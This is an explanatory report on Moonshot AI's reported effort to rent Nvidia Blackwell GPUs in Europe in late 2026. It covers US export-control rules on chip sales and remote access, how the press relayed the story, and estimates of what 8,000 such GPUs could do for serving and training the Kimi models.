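# Moonshot's reported search for Nvidia chips in European data centers

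## Moonshot, Nvidia's chips and the rules on renting them before November 2026

In early November 2026, CNBC reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, was in talks with at least one European data center to rent clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. US export rules at the time made it nearly impossible for Moonshot to buy those chips, in China or anywhere else, but generally did not stop a foreign company that already owned them from renting them to Moonshot.

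### Moonshot and the Kimi models

Yang Zhilin, an AI researcher who trained at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot in 2023. Several large Chinese technology companies back it, including Alibaba, which The Next Web described as both an investor and a computing supplier. Reuters' August 2026 article *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cited unnamed sources as saying that the startup had raised more than $2 billion that May and was preparing for a possible listing in Hong Kong.

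Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and another tester, Arena.ai, ranked it first at building web interfaces. Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23 and published its parameters on November 4, one day before the Tom's Hardware article on the European talks.

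Both models are open-weight, meaning Moonshot publishes their parameters (also called weights) so that anyone can download them, modify them and run the models on their own machines. Few customers will run a model this large themselves because the computing costs too much, analysts told Reuters. Most will pay somebody else to run it.

That somebody may be Moonshot, which sells access to Kimi through its own app and an interface for developers. It may also be a cloud company. According to Reuters' sources, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from services built on K3, in line with the terms it had outlined to other major users of the model. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, confirmed in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the split. Moonshot still needs chips after publishing the weights, because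 it has to run whatever it sells directly on hardware that it owns or rents.

### Training, inference and two generations of chips

AI companies use chips for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model. The developer feeds in large amounts of data, and an algorithm evaluates the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to improve them. Inference is running a finished model to answer users' requests. A training run eventually ends, while inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users. According to CNBC's report, Moonshot wanted the European clusters mainly for inference and had also asked about capacity for training.

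Both kinds of work mostly run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many calculations in parallel. The relevant Nvidia data center GPUs come from two generations, Hopper and the newer Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a version that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Blackwell includes the B200, the B300 and the GB300, which joins Blackwell GPUs to Nvidia's own central processors. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. Customers usually buy servers, often with eight GPUs each, rather than single chips, and network many servers into a cluster.

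In late 2025, Nvidia advertised that a server with 72 of its latest chips ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, ten times better than the previous generation of servers, according to ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot AI* (2025). This is a vendor's figure for whole servers running one model, so it doesn't measure the gain from swapping one chip for another. Nvidia lists only Blackwell as supported hardware for its own packaged version of Kimi K3. Older chips can still run large models, but a company that wants to serve K3 to many paying users has good reason to want Blackwell.

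### Who needed a license to buy

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. BIS said it aimed to limit China's military modernization, including the use of AI to design weapons. The controls also cover goods made abroad with American technology. They apply when someone ships a chip from one foreign country to another, or when a chip changes hands or is put to a new use within a single country.

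Whether a chip is controlled depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of about 36,000. The main controlled category starts at 4,800, with a lower threshold for small chips that have high performance for their size. Every full-strength Hopper and Blackwell chip is therefore far above 4,800.

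For most of the time since 2022, an application to send such a chip to China met a presumption of denial, so BIS would refuse it unless the applicant could show a strong reason for approval. The Trump administration loosened this policy for one class of chips in January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency would judge applications for China case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but the B200 is not under either.

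Even the H200 was subject to heavy conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before each shipment. Total shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the maker's sales of the same product to American users. China also had its own import controls, as Ferreira (2026) noted in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

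BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, required exporters to get a license to supply chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applied wherever the office receiving them was, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by having chips delivered to an office abroad. An exporter would have needed a license to supply a Moonshot subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example.

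A different rule then complicated this test. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with easier treatment for some destinations, and added controls on the parameters of certain closed models. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

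When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it also reorganized its regulations, moving the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from its old section into the new worldwide requirement. When the agency stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether it had also stopped enforcing the test. BIS left the question open for about a year. For much of that time, the best American chips may have been reaching subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies in places like Malaysia, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, though nobody has established how many did.

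The withdrawal's legal status was also in doubt. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) judged that the decision would have little practical effect, because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything, but thought it added to the confusion.

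On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in a memo of about a page, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the headquarters test still applied in every destination outside the United States. BIS reasoned that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered the test, because the test was older than that rule.

The test had also become stricter when the requirement moved. The 2023 version applied only when the exporter knew that the chips were going to a Chinese-headquartered company. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explained that the requirement now carries strict liability, so an exporter who honestly failed to spot a Chinese parent company could still be in breach. But BIS told "bona fide" data center operators, without defining the term, that they could keep using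 chips they already had until further notice.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

All of these requirements apply to chips being delivered to someone. A customer who rents computing time does not receive a chip. The data center keeps the machine, and the customer sends it data and programs over a network and gets results back.

In an advisory opinion of January 13, BIS (2009) answered a company that had asked how export law applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, which were then fairly new ideas. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user, so the service is not subject to the export regulations. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

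The agency took the same line on software in BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014): a foreign user who runs a program on an American server, without downloading it, has not received an export of that program. These two letters, and not any clause that Congress or BIS had written about AI, were the main basis for the practice of renting restricted chips to Chinese companies. As the law firm Wiley put it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls had not barred data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the hardware would have needed a license. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, called this a loophole and placed Moonshot's European approach squarely within it. (Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business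 is renting out GPUs.)

BIS had known about the gap for years, so "loophole" is a fair word for the result but may wrongly suggest an oversight. BIS had stated its position twice in writing and kept it through several rounds of chip controls. It changed course only on November 19, 2026, two weeks after the news about Moonshot, when it published a rule on remote access.

### Where the gap ended

The 2009 opinion had exceptions. A provider that sent its customer controlled software, or technical help that was not publicly available, would be exporting those things even if the computing was free of controls. American citizens and companies also needed a license for any service they knew would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In these regulations, "knew" includes being aware of a high probability that the service would help in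 this way.

In May 2025, on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the agency extended this reasoning to AI. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a license might be needed when a cloud provider would use advanced chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied to companies selling chips to such a provider, providers that switched chips they already held to this use, and any American who supported the work.

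This restriction was narrow for ordinary commercial customers. It applied only if the seller or provider knew about the military purpose, and a company training a general-purpose chatbot does not normally disclose one. In addition, the statement was about training, while Moonshot reportedly wanted the European chips mostly for inference.

Lawyers nevertheless took the guidance seriously because it affected what exporters could be held to know. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) pointed out that such guidance, though not a regulation, can leave exporters with "knowledge" that triggers a license requirement. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* likewise concluded that BIS had put cloud companies with Chinese customers on notice and might later argue that they should have known. BIS also forbade exporters to "self-blind", or avoid a license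 requirement by not asking questions.

BIS said in the statement that it might add foreign companies that trained such models for Chinese customers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if they had broken no rules. A European cloud company that depends on buying Nvidia chips would struggle to survive a listing, so it had reason to be cautious even about work the rules allowed.

Licenses for some chips already included conditions on remote use. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter who wanted to send H200s to China had to give BIS a list of remote users headquartered in China, Russia and six other places, and the receiving facility had to keep unauthorized customers out.

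Even a provider who stayed within all these limits may not have been safe in relying on the gap. An advisory opinion applies to one company and the facts it described, and BIS wrote in the 2009 letter that different facts might lead to different obligations. That company had described customers who stored data or ran pre-determined programs, which is very different from setting aside thousands of GPUs for one Chinese AI developer. The May 2026 memo also required a license for chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company, and BIS could argue that this included servers bought expressly to fill a contract with Moonshot. When BIS issued the November rule, it made claims about the legal status of earlier data center deployments with Chinese remote users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called those claims significant but contestable.

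### One server, three deals

The table shows how US rules in early November 2026 treated three ways for Moonshot to get computing power from a single eight-GPU server. In this hypothetical case, Moonshot has a subsidiary in Germany and there is no known military or weapons use.

| Deal | Blackwell server | H200 server |
|---|---|---|
| An exporter ships it from the United States to Moonshot in Beijing | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
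| An exporter ships it to Moonshot's German subsidiary | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
| An exporter ships it to a German cloud company with no Chinese parent, which rents it to Moonshot | No license that BIS was enforcing | No license that BIS was enforcing |

Moonshot had a better chance of getting the H200 approved for Beijing than for Germany, because the January 2026 relaxation covered only users located in China or Macau and left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies abroad. This is odd for a policy meant to keep computing power away from China, since a server in Germany would be within reach of a friendly government.

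The third deal also depended on who owned the cloud. Alibaba has data centers outside China, but because its headquarters are in China, it needed a license to buy Blackwell servers for those data centers, just as Moonshot would have. Moonshot could not have avoided this by buying the server itself and paying a German company to house it, since the buyer would still have been Chinese. To use the gap, Moonshot had to find a company without a Chinese parent that was willing to buy the hardware, keep it and take the commercial risk.

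In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot, writing that it had "acquired" servers with GB300 chips and had also "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, Stan (2026) reported in *White House*. The difference between buying and renting matters here too. If the first claim is true and nobody held a license, somebody broke the export rules. The second could describe an ordinary rental, which in BIS's long-standing view needed no license.

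## The report that Moonshot approached European data centers

CNBC reported in early November 2026 that Moonshot had approached European data centers about renting Nvidia chips. The story was out by November 5, when Tom's Hardware and Olhar Digital, a Brazilian technology site, both retold it. This account relies on those two retellings and two more from the following days, not on CNBC's own text.

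According to Tom's Hardware, CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs for inference. Moonshot also wanted capacity for training. At eight GPUs per server, an 8,000-GPU cluster would need about 1,000 servers.

The retellings credit CNBC, but their summaries don't say how many people CNBC spoke to or where they worked. Someone at a data center would know what Moonshot had asked for, but probably not why or how many other companies it had asked, while someone at Moonshot would know the plan. The phrase "at least one" would fit a source at a data center, though a careful reporter might use it with any source. The summaries include no comment from Moonshot, Nvidia or a provider.

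The reported priorities fit other outlets' earlier coverage of Moonshot. In July, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Moonshot relied on the slowed-down H20 for inference. The same report cited a researcher at a large Chinese technology company, who said that Chinese AI chips were a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers were waiting months for them. A company with those constraints and a popular new model to serve would naturally look for Blackwell capacity abroad.

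Moonshot also had a plausible reason to want chips for training. Soon after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot was discussing a much larger successor, K4, and needed more advanced Nvidia chips to train it, according to two people cited in The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. For K3, Moonshot had reportedly had to link eight-chip Blackwell servers across several data centers. One large cluster at a single site would have avoided some of that difficulty. All of this makes CNBC's story believable but doesn't confirm it, since anyone guessing at Moonshot's needs in November would have guessed much the same.

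### How the wording changed

The other three retellings are *Startup chinesa tenta contornar restrições dos EUA para acessar chips da Nvidia* (Antonelli, 2026), from Olhar Digital; an article by Hess in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES; and *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026), from the German site Dr. Web. The table compares the headlines and opening lines of all four.

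| Article | What Moonshot was doing | With whom | How much it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, November 5 | "Looked at" data centers (headline); "in talks" (text) | At least one European data center | Clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs |
| Antonelli, November 5 | Negotiating a rental to get around US restrictions | Not specified, in Europe | No figure |
| Hess, November 6 | Seeking remote access | European neoclouds | No figure |
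| Dobler, November 7 | "Is looking for" capacity (headline); "wanted" to rent it (summary) | Not specified, in Europe | At least 8,000 GPUs |

The verbs describe different stages of a deal. Moonshot could look at data centers or seek capacity without getting a reply, but talks require a willing data center. Tom's Hardware used both the weaker and the stronger wording in one article. Dobler's past tense doesn't necessarily mean that Moonshot had given up, because the headline above it is in the present tense and the version from two days earlier described the talks as ongoing.

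"Data center" and "neocloud" can also mean different businesses. Some data center companies rent out only space, power and cooling, and their customers bring their own servers. Such a company would have been little use to Moonshot, which could not legally get Blackwell servers. Hess's word, "neocloud", therefore probably fits the kind of company involved, but only one of the four headlines uses it, and it may be the outlet's interpretation of CNBC's story.

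Tom's Hardware wrote of clusters with at least 8,000 GPUs each, and two such clusters would total at least 16,000. But Dobler gave 8,000 as the minimum for the whole request. The safest reading is that Moonshot asked about at least one cluster of at least 8,000 GPUs.

Some outlets that repeated the report also gave a motive. Antonelli's headline described the startup as trying to get around US restrictions, and Hess wrote that the move would exploit a loophole. Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese labs were trying to export their data because they could not import Nvidia's chips. These explanations seem to be the outlets' own framing, and the one about exporting data fits training better than inference. Moonshot would have to send its training data to Europe to train a model there, but serving a finished Kimi model there would require sending little besides customers' requests, because Moonshot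 publishes the parameters anyway.

Without the framing, the claims that the retellings explicitly attribute to CNBC are fairly modest. According to these claims, Moonshot wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe, mostly for inference but also for training, and was talking to at least one data center.

### What the coverage left open

The summaries give no provider, country, price, contract length or start date, and they do not mention a signed agreement. "Europe" could include countries outside the European Union, such as Norway and the United Kingdom.

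It is also unclear who the customer was, since Moonshot could have signed a lease itself, used a foreign subsidiary or gone through an intermediary. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used a Singaporean subsidiary to gain access to more than 2,000 B200 chips at a site in Norway, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). The subsidiary's name, Spring, did not show that ByteDance was the customer.

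It is also unclear whether the provider already had the GPUs. A provider with 8,000 idle Blackwell chips could start serving Moonshot soon, but one that had to order them would need financing and a place in Nvidia's queue, and would have to tell its lawyers who the order was for. After the May memo from BIS, buying servers specifically for a Moonshot contract carried more legal risk than renting out spare ones.

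### Why an inquiry is weak evidence

Asking a data center about capacity takes little effort. A company that needs 8,000 GPUs will normally ask several suppliers, both to compare prices and because many of them will say no. Five inquiries may therefore be for the same GPUs, and a journalist who hears about one of them cannot tell how serious it was. An inquiry may also fail to produce a deal because the supplier doesn't have the chips, the customer doesn't like the price, or either side's lawyers object.

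A contract is better evidence because it commits both sides to a quantity, a price and a date, and leaves records that others can check. ByteDance's arrangement in Norway became public through a company filing. On November 10, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report about documents for a deal covering 32 servers. Moonshot disputed those documents, so they did not settle the matter, but they did provide specific details to dispute. CNBC's story, as the other outlets relayed it, includes no comparable details.

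Even a signed contract would not show that Moonshot had used any chips, because the provider would still have to install the servers and switch them on, and Moonshot could pull out before then. An estimate of Moonshot's computing power should therefore exclude the 8,000 GPUs. The figure is evidence of what the company thought it could use and perhaps afford.

The inquiry would not by itself have broken US rules either, because those rules governed the supply of chips. US export law also forbids soliciting or attempting a violation, but BIS did not treat an ordinary rental as a violation. Cassia King of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, had told CNBC in August that a Chinese company could legally rent capacity abroad as long as it did not buy or own the hardware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*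 (2026). The phrase "getting around" the restrictions is therefore accurate if it means obtaining the use of chips that Moonshot could not buy, but wrong if it suggests that Moonshot broke the law by asking.

A European provider considering a long lease still had reason to hesitate, because its largest customer might be on a US blacklist before the lease ran out. In July, BIS had told The Information that it was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were getting access to advanced American AI chips. The Commerce Department could put Moonshot on the Entity List if it concluded that the company had used such chips to improperly train its models on an American lab's models.

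### The rush for capacity in November

Conditions for such a deal got worse within days. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota applies to rented capacity, a provider that leased 8,000 GPUs to Moonshot would need to rent at least about 8,300 to non-Chinese customers. A large cloud company could manage this easily, but the quota would rule out the deal for a small neocloud hoping to build its business around one Chinese client.

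On November 12, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China before Washington stopped them. The story, republished by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that a major Chinese cloud provider, also unnamed, had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity overseas, and that some companies had contacted data center operators about reserving it. Two of them said smaller AI labs were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers in Southeast Asia.

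These companies were worried about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives had passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, and it was pending in the Senate. According to Reuters' sources, the companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would give the bill new momentum. On November 8, Huang had admitted to an extramarital affair. The New York Times reported that the woman was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Reuters could not verify that allegation, and China denied it. Megaspeed was under scrutiny on suspicion of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips, and it denied illegally diverting any to China.

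Two of the sources also said that traders had begun to stockpile restricted chips on China's grey market because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling. The same fear was apparently driving up demand for both smuggled and rented chips, though smuggling and renting are legally very different. Bot Mutiny noted that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had told Reuters that its purchases and leases of computing complied with the law.

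The Reuters story makes the general picture more credible, since three people described Chinese companies doing the kind of thing that Moonshot had reportedly done. But it doesn't confirm CNBC's story, because AsiaOne's copy of it mentions neither Moonshot nor Europe, and names only Southeast Asia as a target for new rentals. Developers were also planning the most relevant new sites there. In August, CNBC had cited a count of 31 planned data centers of 100 megawatts or more in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where only two of that size existed.

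The scandal also cannot easily explain why Moonshot was looking at Europe, because CNBC's story was out at least three days before Huang's admission. The company may have feared new restrictions anyway, as the bill had been pending since January. But a shortage of chips for its paying users would alone be enough to explain the search.

Companies that rushed were right about the timing. Besides the bill, the Commerce Department was preparing its own rule on remote access, which could come out that month, according to The Information, as relayed by Forbes and Quartz. Bot Mutiny looked for an announcement on November 15 and found none. On November 17, CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explained what tighter restrictions could mean for the region's data centers. BIS published its rule on November 19.

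Moonshot reacted to the rule by scrapping a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company would presumably have had similar reasons to drop a rental in Europe, but it is unclear whether the European talks were still going on by then or had ever got past the first questions.

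## What 8,000 Blackwell GPUs could do for Moonshot

A cluster of 8,000 Blackwell GPUs could run 500 to 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once. In three months of training, it could instead perform about 16 times as many operations as the main training run of Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model. These totals and the others below for the whole cluster are calculated by multiplying published figures for single chips or small groups, and large clusters seldom scale perfectly.

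### Size, power and rent

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in eight-GPU servers and in racks of 72, so the cluster could consist of 1,000 servers or about 111 racks. The retellings of CNBC's report don't specify which Moonshot wanted, though the difference matters for a model like K3.

Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, says one B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so the chips alone would need about 8 megawatts. If a complete eight-GPU server draws 14 kilowatts, including its other processors, network cards and fans, the total rises to 14 megawatts. Another 25% for cooling and electrical losses would bring it to about 17.5 megawatts. That is less than a fifth of one of the 100-megawatt sites that developers were planning in Southeast Asia.

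Running 8,000 GPUs for a year takes about 70 million GPU-hours (8,000 × 8,760). Published prices per GPU-hour vary widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the November 28 price at $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) gave on-demand list prices of $10.17 to about $14.24 for the B200. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) used a much lower $2.26 to $3.00, which came from the research firm's model of cloud costs rather than late-2026 market prices.

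| Price used | Per GPU-hour | 8,000 GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis' cost model, B300 | $2.26 to $3.00 | $158 million to $210 million |
| EconoTimes, B200 | $9.52 | $667 million |
| EconoTimes, B300 | $10.85 | $760 million |
| Spheron's list of on-demand prices, B200 | $10.17 to $14.24 | $713 million to $998 million |

The November market prices look too high for a deal of this size. Thunder Compute estimates that an eight-GPU B200 server costs $450,000 to $550,000, so 1,000 would cost $450 million to $550 million to buy. At $9.52 per GPU per hour, the owner would earn that back in eight to ten months, before paying for electricity and the building. A customer who committed to a year or more could presumably bargain for less. Even so, several hundred million dollars would be a lot for a startup that had reportedly raised a little over $2 billion in May.

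### What one copy of Kimi K3 needs

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its parameters for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes). Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks called experts. A router scores them for each token and picks 16, and two shared experts process every token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or under 4%, for each token.

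All 2.8 trillion parameters have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot stores most of them in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. That comes to 1.4 terabytes. The format also needs a scaling factor for each group of 32 parameters, which adds roughly 0.09 terabytes. Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision, including the shared experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes on disk, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that hosts the model.

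Eight B200s have at most 1.54 terabytes of memory (192 gigabytes each), slightly too little for K3. Eight B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, have 2.3 terabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, likewise reports that K3 barely fits on one eight-GPU B300 server and needs at least 16 B200s. The 8,000 GPUs could therefore hold 1,000 copies if they were B300s, or 500 if they were B200s. Nvidia's guide to its own serving software lists a configuration with 32 H200s per copy, so 8,000 of those older chips would hold only 250 copies.

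To serve the model well, a server needs memory for each user's session as well as for the model itself, because it caches intermediate results from text the model has already read. In *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on one B300 server. Throughput stopped rising when more than eight sessions ran at once. The cache had run out of room, and the share of input that the server could reuse fell below 10%, when in theory it could have been 95%.

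### Why linked GPUs help

Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more chips joined by very fast links. Spreading the experts over more GPUs leaves each with fewer to store. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a technical paper on running the model, gives 112 experts per layer on each GPU when the experts are split across eight GPUs, and 28 when they are split across 32. If the whole model were split evenly, its parameters would take up about 195 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, or 49 on each of 32. On B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each, the 32-GPU split would leave far more space per GPU for users' sessions.

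The larger group also uses each expert more efficiently. A GPU has to read an expert's parameters from memory to apply it, which takes about as long for one token as for several dozen. With eight tokens in progress, the router makes 128 choices (8 × 16) among 896 experts in each layer, so most of the chosen experts process only one token. With 5,600 tokens in progress, each expert processes 100 on average. A large group of GPUs, unlike a single server, can hold enough sessions to give each expert that many tokens.

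The price is communication. In every layer with routed experts, the GPUs have to send each token's data to wherever its experts are and collect the results. Chen and colleagues express the time spent on this, relative to the time spent computing, as

T_comm / T_comp = (P × F) / (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

Here P is the number of bytes sent for each value in a token's data, F is the GPU's computing speed, m is the inner width of an expert (3,072 in K3), B is the bandwidth of the links and E is the number of GPUs sharing the experts. Going from eight GPUs to 64 raises the last factor only from 0.875 to 0.98, while halving the bandwidth doubles the whole ratio.

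This is why the kind of server matters. Nvidia's fast NVLink connections join all the chips in a 72-GPU rack, but in eight-GPU servers they join only the chips within each server, and traffic between servers goes over a much slower network. To avoid that network, the American neocloud CoreWeave keeps each copy of K3 inside one group of NVLink-connected chips, with up to nine copies in a rack. Moonshot could not follow its own advice on 64 chips with ordinary eight-GPU servers, so 111 racks would probably serve K3 better than 1,000 such servers, even with about the same number of GPUs.

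According to vLLM, spreading the experts across many GPUs can slow down each user's answers because the network becomes the bottleneck. K3 benefits from dozens of linked GPUs, but a single copy of the model wouldn't benefit from thousands. For inference, the 8,000 GPUs would work as about 125 separate groups of 64.

### How many users the cluster could serve

A provider has to choose between fast answers and many users. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis measured how many tokens per second, input and output combined, a B300 could process when each user received K3's output at a given speed. Coding agents reread long histories and write short replies. Chen and colleagues reported that the median turn in this test had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, so output was about 0.3% of the total. The last two columns below scale the measurements to 8,000 GPUs and use the medians to estimate the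 output.

| Output speed per user (tokens/s) | Measured total per GPU (tokens/s) | Total for 8,000 GPUs (tokens/s) | Output for 8,000 GPUs (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,855 | 63 million | 196,000 |
| 50 | 6,083 | 49 million | 152,000 |
| 100 | 4,051 | 32 million | 101,000 |
| 200 | 2,027 | 16 million | 51,000 |

At 50 tokens per second, the cluster could generate text for about 3,000 users at once. Many more could have sessions open, since a coding agent spends much of its time waiting for tools to finish. The same rate would allow about 30 million turns a day, or roughly 450,000 coding sessions at a median of 65 turns each, if the cluster is always full. Ordinary chat has much shorter inputs, so its numbers would be quite different.

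Other benchmarks show how much throughput depends on the setup. CoreWeave reached 198,000 tokens per minute per GPU on GB300s, or 3,300 per second, with 32 users sharing 16 GPUs. This figure must include input tokens, although CoreWeave's description suggests that it counts only output. Otherwise, each user would have received 1,650 output tokens per second, more than four times the 370 that vLLM achieved for a single user on the same kind of chip. At 8,000 GPUs, CoreWeave's rate gives 26 million tokens per second, about half of SemiAnalysis' result at 50 tokens per second per user.

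Lambda, another GPU cloud, got only 298 output tokens per second from 16 B200s in two servers. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs would produce 149,000 tokens per second. That is almost exactly the estimate from SemiAnalysis' data, but the match is a coincidence. Lambda's users had inputs of about 8,000 tokens and each received a slow nine tokens per second.

Such a cluster might not pay for itself. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million input tokens reused from its cache. It reports that more than 90% of input in coding work is reusable. If the true share is between 90% and 95%, a median turn brings in 7 to 9 cents, and a full cluster would earn about $740 million to $940 million a year. Renting 8,000 B300s at the November market price would cost $760 million. No cluster is full around the clock, so to break even Moonshot would need a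 much lower rent, more efficient software or more profitable customers.

According to vLLM, K3.1 Pro, the October successor to K3, uses sparse attention, which consults only selected parts of the earlier text, and a more compact cache. Both should let a server handle more long sessions, so benchmarks of K3 are only a rough guide to what Moonshot could have served by November.

### What it could train

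For training, the usual estimate multiplies the number of GPUs by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time in seconds. If 8,000 B200s achieve 35% of their 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for 90 days, the total is

8,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 operations.

The 35% is an assumption. The result would be 2.8 × 10^25 at 20% and 7 × 10^25 at 50%. Training in 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed, though not every part of a training run can use them.

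Moonshot's Kimi K2 model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to produce the output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training Kimi K2 therefore took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which the 8,000 GPUs could finish in five or six days.

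K3's training compute is harder to estimate because its model card doesn't give the number of training tokens. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, its 104 billion active parameters would have required about 10^25 operations, or 18 days on the cluster. With 30 trillion tokens, it would have required about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, or 35 days. On either assumption, Moonshot could have repeated K3's main training run on 8,000 Blackwell GPUs well within three months.

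Moonshot also uses computing more efficiently than it did before. Its technical report on K3 estimates that the new design, data and training methods match K2's accuracy at predicting text with 2.5 times fewer operations, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. If that gain holds at larger scale, 4.9 × 10^25 operations would achieve what used to take about 1.2 × 10^26.

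These estimates cover only the main training run, not experiments, failed attempts or the later stages of training. Moonshot would also be unlikely to use all 8,000 GPUs for one job while its paying users were short of capacity. In July, the company had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

### Inference clusters and training clusters

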